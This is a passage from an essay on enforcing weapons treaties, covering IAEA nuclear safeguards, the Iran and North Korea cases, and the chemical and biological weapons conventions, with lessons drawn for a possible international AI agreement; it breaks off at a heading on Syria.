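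Another approach is to compare the same country before and after it joins a treaty, but conditions may have been improving anyway. If a country's human rights score rises by one point every year, its average will be higher after ratification even if the treaty has no effect. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that the improvements in human rights that several newer studies attribute to treaties may instead reflect such long-term trends.

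### Nuclear weapons: the treaty and the American threat

Among large treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, comes closest to a ban on a powerful military technology. All but five of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu published the most careful statistical study of the treaty's effect. They reviewed 13 earlier quantitative studies and found that six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

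*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in which each observation was one country in one year. The study estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members with non-members that had similar characteristics. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for members. The difference was statistically significant, and an unmeasured factor would have had to be quite large to reverse it.

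Such a factor could exist, because governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide the fact. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change a result, because few states have ever sought nuclear weapons and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. CSIS still considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question.

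Even if the whole effect is real, the estimate does not separate its causes. A state that joins the NPT makes a promise, admits inspectors, and exposes itself to punishment by other states if it cheats. CSIS describes one way these could work together. A new government with nuclear ambitions may inherit a treaty its predecessor signed, and find that expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to powerful countries. The inspectors would then be useful even if they never caught anyone, but only because some state was prepared to act on the warning.

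For many countries, that state was the United States. From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off economic and military support to countries that pursued nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this threat stopped states from starting programmes, although sanctions rarely ended programmes already under way. Brown University's profile of his work, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple had done so since.

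The success is "secret" because of another selection problem. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb. Seven depend so heavily on American support that the threat of sanctions deters them, while the other three go ahead and endure the sanctions. Anyone who counts only the sanctions Washington imposed will find three failures in three cases, although the policy prevented seven of the ten programmes.

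Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), tested the argument by comparing countries that depended on the United States to different degrees. Dependent countries were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy existed, and Miller attributes most of the decline in proliferation to the threat of sanctions. He also studied Pakistan and Taiwan, and concluded that the threat could stop an existing programme if the country depended on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on American sanctions convincing when she discussed his later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars.

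The effect of dependence is hard to isolate, however, because a country that relies on American aid often has American military protection as well, and may feel less need for a bomb. Miller and the two treaty researchers are also partly explaining the same decline. Pressure from allies was one reason countries joined the NPT, so some of the treaty's apparent effect may be due to American power. Some of the apparent effect of sanctions may also depend on the treaty, because it defined what counted as a violation.

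Miller's result is the best statistical evidence here for leaving punishment to states. The United States could make its threat without a vote by an international body, and the threat seems to have worked at the most important stage, before a programme began. Like the threat to withhold advanced chips, this method is much less useful against a rival that can do without American support, and useless against the United States itself.

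Enforcement through sanctions also requires the target government to believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. In recommendations published by the Center for a New American Security, Miller (2019) urged the US government to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, and to stop withholding it over unrelated disputes. An enforcing country may find this hard if it has many other disputes with the target.

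### What states write into their treaties

If formal penalties and inspections help, states would probably use them, and they often do. In *The Continent of International Law*, Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty register, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling avoids judging international law by its few famous treaties. Just over half of the agreements provided for monitoring, though this included self-reporting by states.

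Sixty-three per cent of disarmament agreements gave an intergovernmental organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. Governments have therefore often accepted a common body for monitoring weapons, the task for which the theoretical case for such a body is strongest. These percentages cover only agreements that states concluded, so they omit cases in which a refusal to admit inspectors prevented an agreement.

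Almost half of the agreements on economics and on human rights contained formal punishment provisions, compared with a much smaller share of those on the environment and security. These provisions usually delegated punishment to an existing organisation, though some left it to the member states. The average agreement did not create an intergovernmental body. An AI treaty that relied on existing institutions for penalties would therefore follow common practice, unlike one that created a new agency with powers to punish.

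A treaty without written penalties may still be enforced. Koremenos points out in a separate paper that the NPT has no punishment provisions, whereas the international coffee agreements of the 1960s specified theirs in great detail. She argues that states sometimes omit such provisions deliberately and rely on informal punishment. Miller's account of American sanctions fits her argument. A researcher who sorted treaties by their text would classify the NPT as unenforced, although a government that violated it could lose much more than one that exceeded its coffee quota.

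Koremenos's main argument is that states fit the design of an agreement to the problem they face, and add central punishment when members are strongly tempted to cheat. Treaties with penalties would then tend to deal with harder problems, and Hoffman and colleagues' comparison would understate how useful penalties are. The bias could also run the other way, if states accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep. Either way, a difference in results between treaties with and without penalties does not reliably measure what adding penalties would do.

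A treaty can provide for penalties without creating a global agency. *The Continent of International Law* treats monitoring, punishment and dispute settlement as separate choices, each of which states can centralise or keep for themselves. A study that finds benefits from "enforcement mechanisms" could therefore support an arrangement like the World Trade Organization's, in which a recognised body decides when punishment is allowed and states carry out all of it.

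The evidence is thinnest for the countries that matter most to frontier AI. The NPT let five powers, including the United States, Russia and China, keep the weapons it denied to others, so its record mostly concerns states that agreed not to build weapons they did not yet have. Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among three or more countries, which excludes the arms agreements between Washington and Moscow and would exclude an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing. Very few treaties have bound major powers on a technology they valued, so researchers can learn little about such treaties from statistics.

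## Case history: nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments considered a supranational body for nuclear technology before they settled on inspections. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and own or manage every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do research and other less dangerous work under licence and inspection. Once the authority was working, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

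The Baruch Plan drew on an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which questioned whether inspectors could police nationally owned plants. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge what its managers intended. If an international authority alone could run such plants, anyone else who built one would plainly be breaking the rules. Baruch also demanded that permanent members of the UN Security Council be unable to veto punishment, so that none could protect itself or an ally.

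Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a treaty that relied on national enforcement. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would pass laws within six months to punish anyone who broke the ban. The draft provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections in 1947 but insisted on keeping its veto over punishment.

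Baruch's plan would have let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union, a closed country, before the United States gave up its bombs. The United States could also count on a majority in the UN, so Soviet leaders expected any body in which they had no veto to side against them. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, also blames the plan's failure on excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

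Stalin might have refused any plan that stopped his own programme, so nobody can say whether fairer terms would have succeeded. The order of the steps was still a problem, because the Soviet Union, which was behind, had to stop first while the United States kept its weapons and its knowledge of how to make them.

### Inspectors instead of owners

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, had a far smaller role. States kept their uranium mines and nuclear plants. The agency helped them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspected only what they placed under its safeguards, often because a supplier had required safeguards as a condition of sale.

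The NPT of 1968 greatly broadened inspection by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they received access to civilian technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

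### How safeguards work

Safeguards begin with national bookkeeping. Each state runs an accounting system under its own law, which obliges plant operators to measure their nuclear material and record every change. The government sends the IAEA these accounts and the design of each plant. Inspectors then check whether the material is there, using a simple balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

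If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg. If inspectors find 548 kg, the missing 2 kg may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes, or material that someone has taken. Inspectors weigh containers and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras record movements, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

The IAEA measures the importance of a loss in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make a nuclear bomb, allowing for waste:

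- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium at lower enrichment.

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction in a bomb, makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent, while weapons normally use about 90 per cent. Before June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That stock contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities of 25 kg each. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* therefore describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

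Inspectors also have to discover missing material in time. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn either into weapon parts within weeks.

Accounting is less reliable in very large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1 per cent measurement error would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely more on cameras, seals and a continuous presence.

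If inspectors suspect a violation, the agency's head reports it to the 35-government Board of Governors, which decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's founding statute, quoted in ABP Live's opinion article *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), states that the Board "shall report" such a finding to the UN Security Council, but it sets no deadline. The Security Council can impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member objects.

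| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Measure and record the material | Plant operators, under national law |
| Declare it | National governments |
| Check the declaration | IAEA inspectors |
| Find a violation | The IAEA Board, made up of governments |
| Order sanctions binding on all states | The UN Security Council |
| Apply the sanctions | National governments |

The IAEA can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that it has no authority to intervene directly. National officials therefore do most of the daily work and punish violations. IAEA inspectors act as a check on those officials' governments.

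IAEA inspections are routine in most of the world. In September 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field over the previous year and worked at more than 1,400 sites, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. About 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material were under safeguards.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

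Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let inspectors visit its declared plants. In the 1980s it secretly tried to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at the same research centre the inspectors were visiting. They had no routine right to look inside those buildings, because Iraq had not declared any nuclear material there. The IAEA uncovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. Intelligence from governments and an Iraqi defector helped them find it.

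Detection had failed because inspectors could verify what Iraq had declared but not whether it had left anything out. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to address this. A state that accepts it must also declare places that contain no nuclear material, such as uranium research laboratories and factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

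States are free to refuse the Additional Protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) states that without the protocol, the agency cannot credibly assure other countries that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) calls safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq. This overstates the IAEA's record on secret sites, because people outside the agency found at least two of them first. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor.

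### Euratom: inspectors who can give orders

Western Europe went further than the IAEA towards a supranational system. The Euratom treaty, which six countries signed in 1957, lets inspectors from the European Commission, the European Union's executive, check civilian nuclear material throughout the bloc. The Commission's rules bind companies directly. If a company breaks them, the Commission can warn it, place it under outside administration for up to four months, or withdraw its nuclear material. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel manufacturer under administration.

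The treaty makes the European Community the legal owner of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, although companies keep the right to use them. No government has come closer to Baruch's idea of international ownership. But national authorities must ensure that penalties take effect, and the treaty excludes material for defence. France, which has nuclear weapons, therefore accepts compulsory foreign inspection of its civilian plants but not of its weapons programme.

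Euratom also offers a rare example of a national regulator replacing a supranational one. When Britain left Euratom at the end of 2020, its Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the European Commission's inspections. This was relatively easy because Britain already had nuclear weapons, so other countries didn't need assurance that it wasn't secretly trying to get them. In a country without nuclear weapons, a national regulator couldn't provide that assurance on its own.

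### The Nuclear Suppliers Group: national enforcement by agreement

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by agreeing on common conditions for sales. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. It has no inspectors and no power to punish. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each government then writes them into its export laws, grants licences and prosecutes smugglers.

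After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to control equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It also made IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material a general condition of nuclear sales. This gives a country that wants to import a reactor a commercial reason to admit inspectors, so national export controls strengthen the IAEA.

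Smugglers look for countries with weak laws. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made parts for the Libyan order. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to adopt and enforce laws against such trade, but left enforcement to each state. Members of the group have also made exceptions for political reasons. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main safeguards condition at the urging of the United States, although India had never joined the NPT.

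### North Korea: a violation that nobody could punish

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors chemically analyzed samples and found that it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two hidden sites that appeared to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to those sites, and North Korea refused.

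The Board acted quickly, finding North Korea in violation on 1 April and referring it to the Security Council. By then, North Korea had announced that it would leave the NPT. China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, but feared a war that could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea.

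The United States negotiated instead, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, which American intelligence had detected and inspectors had not. The United States stopped the fuel shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

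The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test and tightened them after later ones, but North Korea already had the weapon. North Korea also had little American support to lose, so the threat that Miller credits with stopping other countries' programmes gave Washington little influence. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*, a Vietnamese report on a November 2026 statement by Grossi, describes construction to expand the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009, and the agency now monitors it largely by satellite.

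### Iran: from discovery to the 2025 strikes

Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme for about eighteen years when an opposition group exposed the Natanz site in 2002. Inspectors then established much of what Iran had done. The IAEA's Board found Iran in violation in September 2005, but waited until February 2006 to report it to the Security Council while European governments tried to negotiate. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enrichment and, when it refused, imposed several rounds of sanctions with Russian and Chinese support.

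Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from the sanctions. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, explains that the limits were meant to keep Iran about a year from having a bomb if it decided to build one, which would give other countries time to react. Although the inspections were sound and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. From 2019, Iran exceeded the limits step by step.

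On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. According to The Durango Herald, Iran accused the agency, without evidence, of helping the attackers. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

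The strikes damaged the enrichment plants but also ended monitoring of the uranium. The IAEA had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. Afterwards, even the governments that had carried out the strikes could not say for certain what was left. According to Newsday, President Trump said the sites were "obliterated", while a preliminary American intelligence report found that they were badly damaged but not destroyed. The head of the CIA later told lawmakers that most of the enriched uranium was probably buried under rubble, but no outsider can confirm this without visiting the sites.

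Inspectors returned to Iran briefly. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on terms for new inspections, and by November the IAEA (2025) had checked many of the undamaged sites. But France, Germany and Britain had already started a process to restore UN sanctions, as UN News (2025) reported. On 20 November the Board demanded more information about Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

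Since then the IAEA has been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant, which it visited in June and September 2026. Iran says inspections elsewhere can't resume until the United States stops threatening it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The agency doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants is. On 13 November 2026 it reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By then it had gone seventeen months without checking material that it aims to check about once a month.

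On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after its June 2025 finding, the Board voted by 23 to 3 to report the finding to the Security Council. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany called the referral mandatory and described the delay as "patience and prudence". Russia and China voted against the referral. Both have a veto in the Security Council, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

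The negotiators of the 2015 deal had foreseen the problem of the veto. Under their "snapback" procedure, if a member of the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that vetoed that vote would bring the sanctions back, so the effect was similar to Baruch's punishment without a veto. The three European governments invoked the procedure on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China refuse to recognise the result. At a 2026 meeting recorded in the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*, China maintained that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Security Council had finished with the matter. The procedure could restore the sanctions in law, but two major powers could still decline to apply them.

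Before 2002, Iran successfully hid nuclear work from the inspectors. Since then, the IAEA's measurements have been good whenever it had access, and the failures have mostly been in what governments did with the results. Bombing Iran's nuclear plants also harmed verification, because Iran had shown inspectors where the plants were. Other governments might now reasonably fear that accepting inspections would help an enemy choose targets, even if the inspectors kept every secret. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between transparency and security.

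### The countries that safeguards hardly restrain

The NPT requires only members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have each volunteered some civilian sites for IAEA inspection, but they choose which sites are eligible and can withdraw them. The agency inspects few of these sites because confirming that no material is missing would show little about a country that may legally make nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and accept safeguards only on particular sites.

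The IAEA's record is a poor guide to an AI agreement, which would have to restrain the United States and China. Under the NPT, both can refuse the kind of inspection such an agreement might require. France's acceptance of Euratom inspectors shows that a nuclear power can open its civilian industry to outsiders with real authority, but France did so within a close union of allied neighbours. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate treaties with each other.

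### Would the model work for AI?

Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear safeguards depend on physical constraints that AI lacks. A country can't build a bomb without rare materials, which leave measurable traces. AI consists mainly of software, which people can copy and share, and companies are using it throughout the economy. Critics in Hatz's review add that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that private companies, rather than governments, lead its development.

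Copying is the most serious of these difficulties for an inspector. Uranium accounting works because material that leaves a container must be somewhere else. When someone copies a trained model, the original stays in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. An inspector can also learn something about what an owner has done with uranium by measuring its enrichment, but cannot work out from a count of chips what calculations they have run.

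Supporters of the analogy reply that an agency could focus on hardware. Baker, in one of the studies Hatz reviews, argues that verifying an AI agreement could be about as manageable as verifying a nuclear one if the checks focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. Brundage thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, and one company in the Netherlands, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. The largest data centres also cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

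This reply is persuasive for new large training runs but weaker for models that already exist, since running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. Chip supply may also become less concentrated as China builds up its own industry. For now, the United States and its allies control the critical companies, so an agreement based on restricting chips could look to Beijing much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. China would have more reason to accept an agreement that also limited American training runs from the start.

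Afina and Lewis saw no hard evidence in 2023 that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger of nuclear weapons. Agreement about the danger helps, but it did not lead quickly to strong nuclear controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had the bomb. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite such differences, because it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

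Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" but cites Iran as an example of its limits. The agency he proposes would have access to the largest data centres and audit the systems there against basic safety and security standards. It would need enough credibility for rivals to accept its findings. He expects it to work best where governments want the same thing, such as preventing anyone from using AI to make biological weapons. Each government could then keep basic precautions in place without fearing that the others had dropped theirs.

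He also warns of a "last mile" that inspectors might not reach. They could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but the top hundred would be much harder and the top thousand harder still. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research. Similarly, the American and Israeli governments largely agreed about Iran's uranium enrichment but apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a bomb.

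Governments may also have less time to respond to violations of AI rules. The 2015 deal aimed to give other governments about a year to respond if Iran decided to build a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds, although others could take months. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help human inspectors keep up, but nobody yet knows which risks this would work for.

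Faster detection would not solve the problem that defeated the IAEA in North Korea. An agency can report that a state has broken the rules, but if that state believes that breaking them makes it safer, other governments still have to decide what they are willing to do. Brundage therefore thinks an AI agency may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient. Wasil argues from the same history that an AI agreement should aim to give researchers time to work on controlling advanced systems, not to delay those systems forever. His reason is that agreements weaken as governments and their interests change.

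## Case history: the chemical and biological weapons treaties compared

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, does the same for poisonous chemicals and also bans their use. More than 185 countries belong to each. The chemical treaty created an inspecting agency, the OPCW in The Hague, while the biological treaty has no inspectors and leaves enforcement almost entirely to its members. Comparing the two is the closest thing in history to a test of what an inspecting agency adds to national enforcement.

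Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. They forbid anything relevant unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from the negotiations in Geneva, explains that the biological weapons ban therefore covers germs nobody has discovered yet. The drawback is that the same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends.

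| Job | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the ban to people and firms | Each state | Each state |
| Declare relevant sites | States, as a legal duty | States, in yearly reports that many never send |
| Check the declarations | OPCW inspectors | Nobody |
| Investigate a suspected breach | OPCW, usually at a state's request | The UN Security Council, at a state's request |
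| Judge the breach | Member states, by vote if necessary | The Security Council, subject to veto |
| Punish | States; members can also suspend a violator's rights | States |
| Permanent staff | About 500 | Four |

### National laws and international inspectors

The chemical treaty requires members to make its bans part of their criminal law, covering everyone on their territory and their citizens abroad. Each member must also set up a National Authority, an office that collects information from industry and deals with the OPCW. The official explanation of India's law, published on the legal database Indian Kanoon, describes this work as continuous collection of data from industrial units all over the country.

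National police are also better placed than foreign inspectors to stop small groups. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. An agency that visits declared chemical plants would probably not have found the sect's laboratory. But many governments have been slow to pass the necessary laws. By the early 2020s, only about 120 of the OPCW's 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures it looks for.

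What a country must declare depends on how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it:

- Schedule 1 lists chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard agent. A country may hold one tonne in total, and must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams a year.
- Schedule 2 lists chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both ink and mustard agent.
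- Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A country must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year.

Large plants that make other organic chemicals must also report, because their owners could convert them. OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared sites. According to the American Chemical Society, they made more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then they had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. These routine visits are cooperative and are meant to verify what the country has declared, so they can miss whatever a government leaves off its list, as nuclear inspections did in Iraq before 1991.

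### The inspection nobody requests

The treaty deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-government Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation. On paper, these rules do much to resolve the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

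No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The only ones held have been exercises, such as a trial in the United States that the OPCW announced in August 2001. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not request an inspection there. Governments have reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and the accused state may retaliate with a challenge of its own. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it.

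*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. Inspectors might have produced evidence that other governments trusted more than American intelligence. But they would have needed a government that had already misled them to give them safe passage through a country at war.

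The OPCW has little power to act when governments do not. The International Peace Institute (2017) described its director-general as able to start investigations of serious allegations, and from 2014 the agency sent fact-finding teams to Syria with the Syrian government's consent. But in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general told governments that his staff could not initiate any investigation under the treaty. An AI agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by letting its own agency choose sites at random. A visit would then not be an accusation, and no government would have to request it.

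### How the United States weakened the rules in its own law

In 1998, Congress passed the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States. The law lets the president refuse an inspection of any site in the country if it might threaten national security. The treaty contains no such exception for challenge inspections. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, which the treaty allows if the laboratories are approved, and it narrows the range of chemical plants that have to report.

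The treaty forbids states to attach reservations to its articles when they join, but Congress achieved a similar result through domestic legislation, which the OPCW can't strike down. No one has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to block one. But the exception gives other governments a precedent, and the United States would find it hard to object if Russia or Iran passed the same law.

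Any arrangement that relies on national enforcement has a serious problem, because each state can change the terms when it turns a treaty into its own law. The exceptions it adds are likely to cover the places its rivals most want to see. AI laws already exclude military and national-security systems, so an AI agreement would need to address those exclusions directly.

### The declared stockpiles

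Eight countries declared chemical weapons when they joined the treaty, totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent. By 7 July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under OPCW supervision. Russia had the largest stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished on 27 September 2017. The United States had about 27,800 tonnes and was the last to finish. Inspectors monitored the destruction plants continuously while they operated.

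The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed extensions only to April 2012. Russia finished destroying its weapons more than five years after that final date, and the United States more than eleven. Other members accepted the delays in return for regular reports and visits, since both governments were clearly still destroying their weapons. Albania missed the 2007 deadline by less than three months, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. These delays fit Chayes and Chayes' account of breaches caused by a lack of capacity.

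The treaty only partly explains the result. In 1985, long before the treaty existed, Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile, and ageing shells full of nerve agent endangered people living nearby. However, a 1990 agreement between Washington and Moscow to destroy most of their weapons never took effect. The OPCW later supplied inspectors whom both accepted, and their work gave each country good evidence that the other's declared stockpile was shrinking.

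The biological treaty had no such procedure. It gave members nine months to destroy their weapons or convert them to peaceful use. In 1975 the Soviet Union announced that it had no biological weapons, and nobody had the right to check.

### Novichok

In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement.

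The OPCW's certificate was accurate about the weapons Russia had declared, because inspectors had verified their destruction, but it couldn't establish that Russia had declared everything. A few grams made in a laboratory are also far harder to find than thousands of tonnes in military depots.

The response to Salisbury divided the work much as supporters of an inspecting agency recommend. British police identified suspects, and British scientists identified the poison. More than twenty governments began expelling Russian diplomats on 26 March, without waiting for the OPCW. On 12 April the agency, which had taken its own samples, confirmed the scientists' result but did not say who was responsible. Its confirmation still mattered because Russia disputed the British account, and governments without their own laboratories could rely on the OPCW's finding about the chemical.

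This did not deter another attack. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent, and laboratories in several countries and the OPCW confirmed the type of poison. Forty-five governments formally questioned Russia under the treaty in October 2021, but they didn't request a challenge inspection. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council, which was embarrassing but otherwise did it little harm.

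Novichoks also exposed a weakness in regulating chemicals by list. The treaty's general ban on poisons as weapons always covered them, but the schedules did not name them, so countries had no specific duty to declare them. Members added several families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had expanded the schedules. An AI agreement that applies only above a fixed amount of computing power would have a similar gap if developers learned to produce the same capabilities with less.

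### Syria

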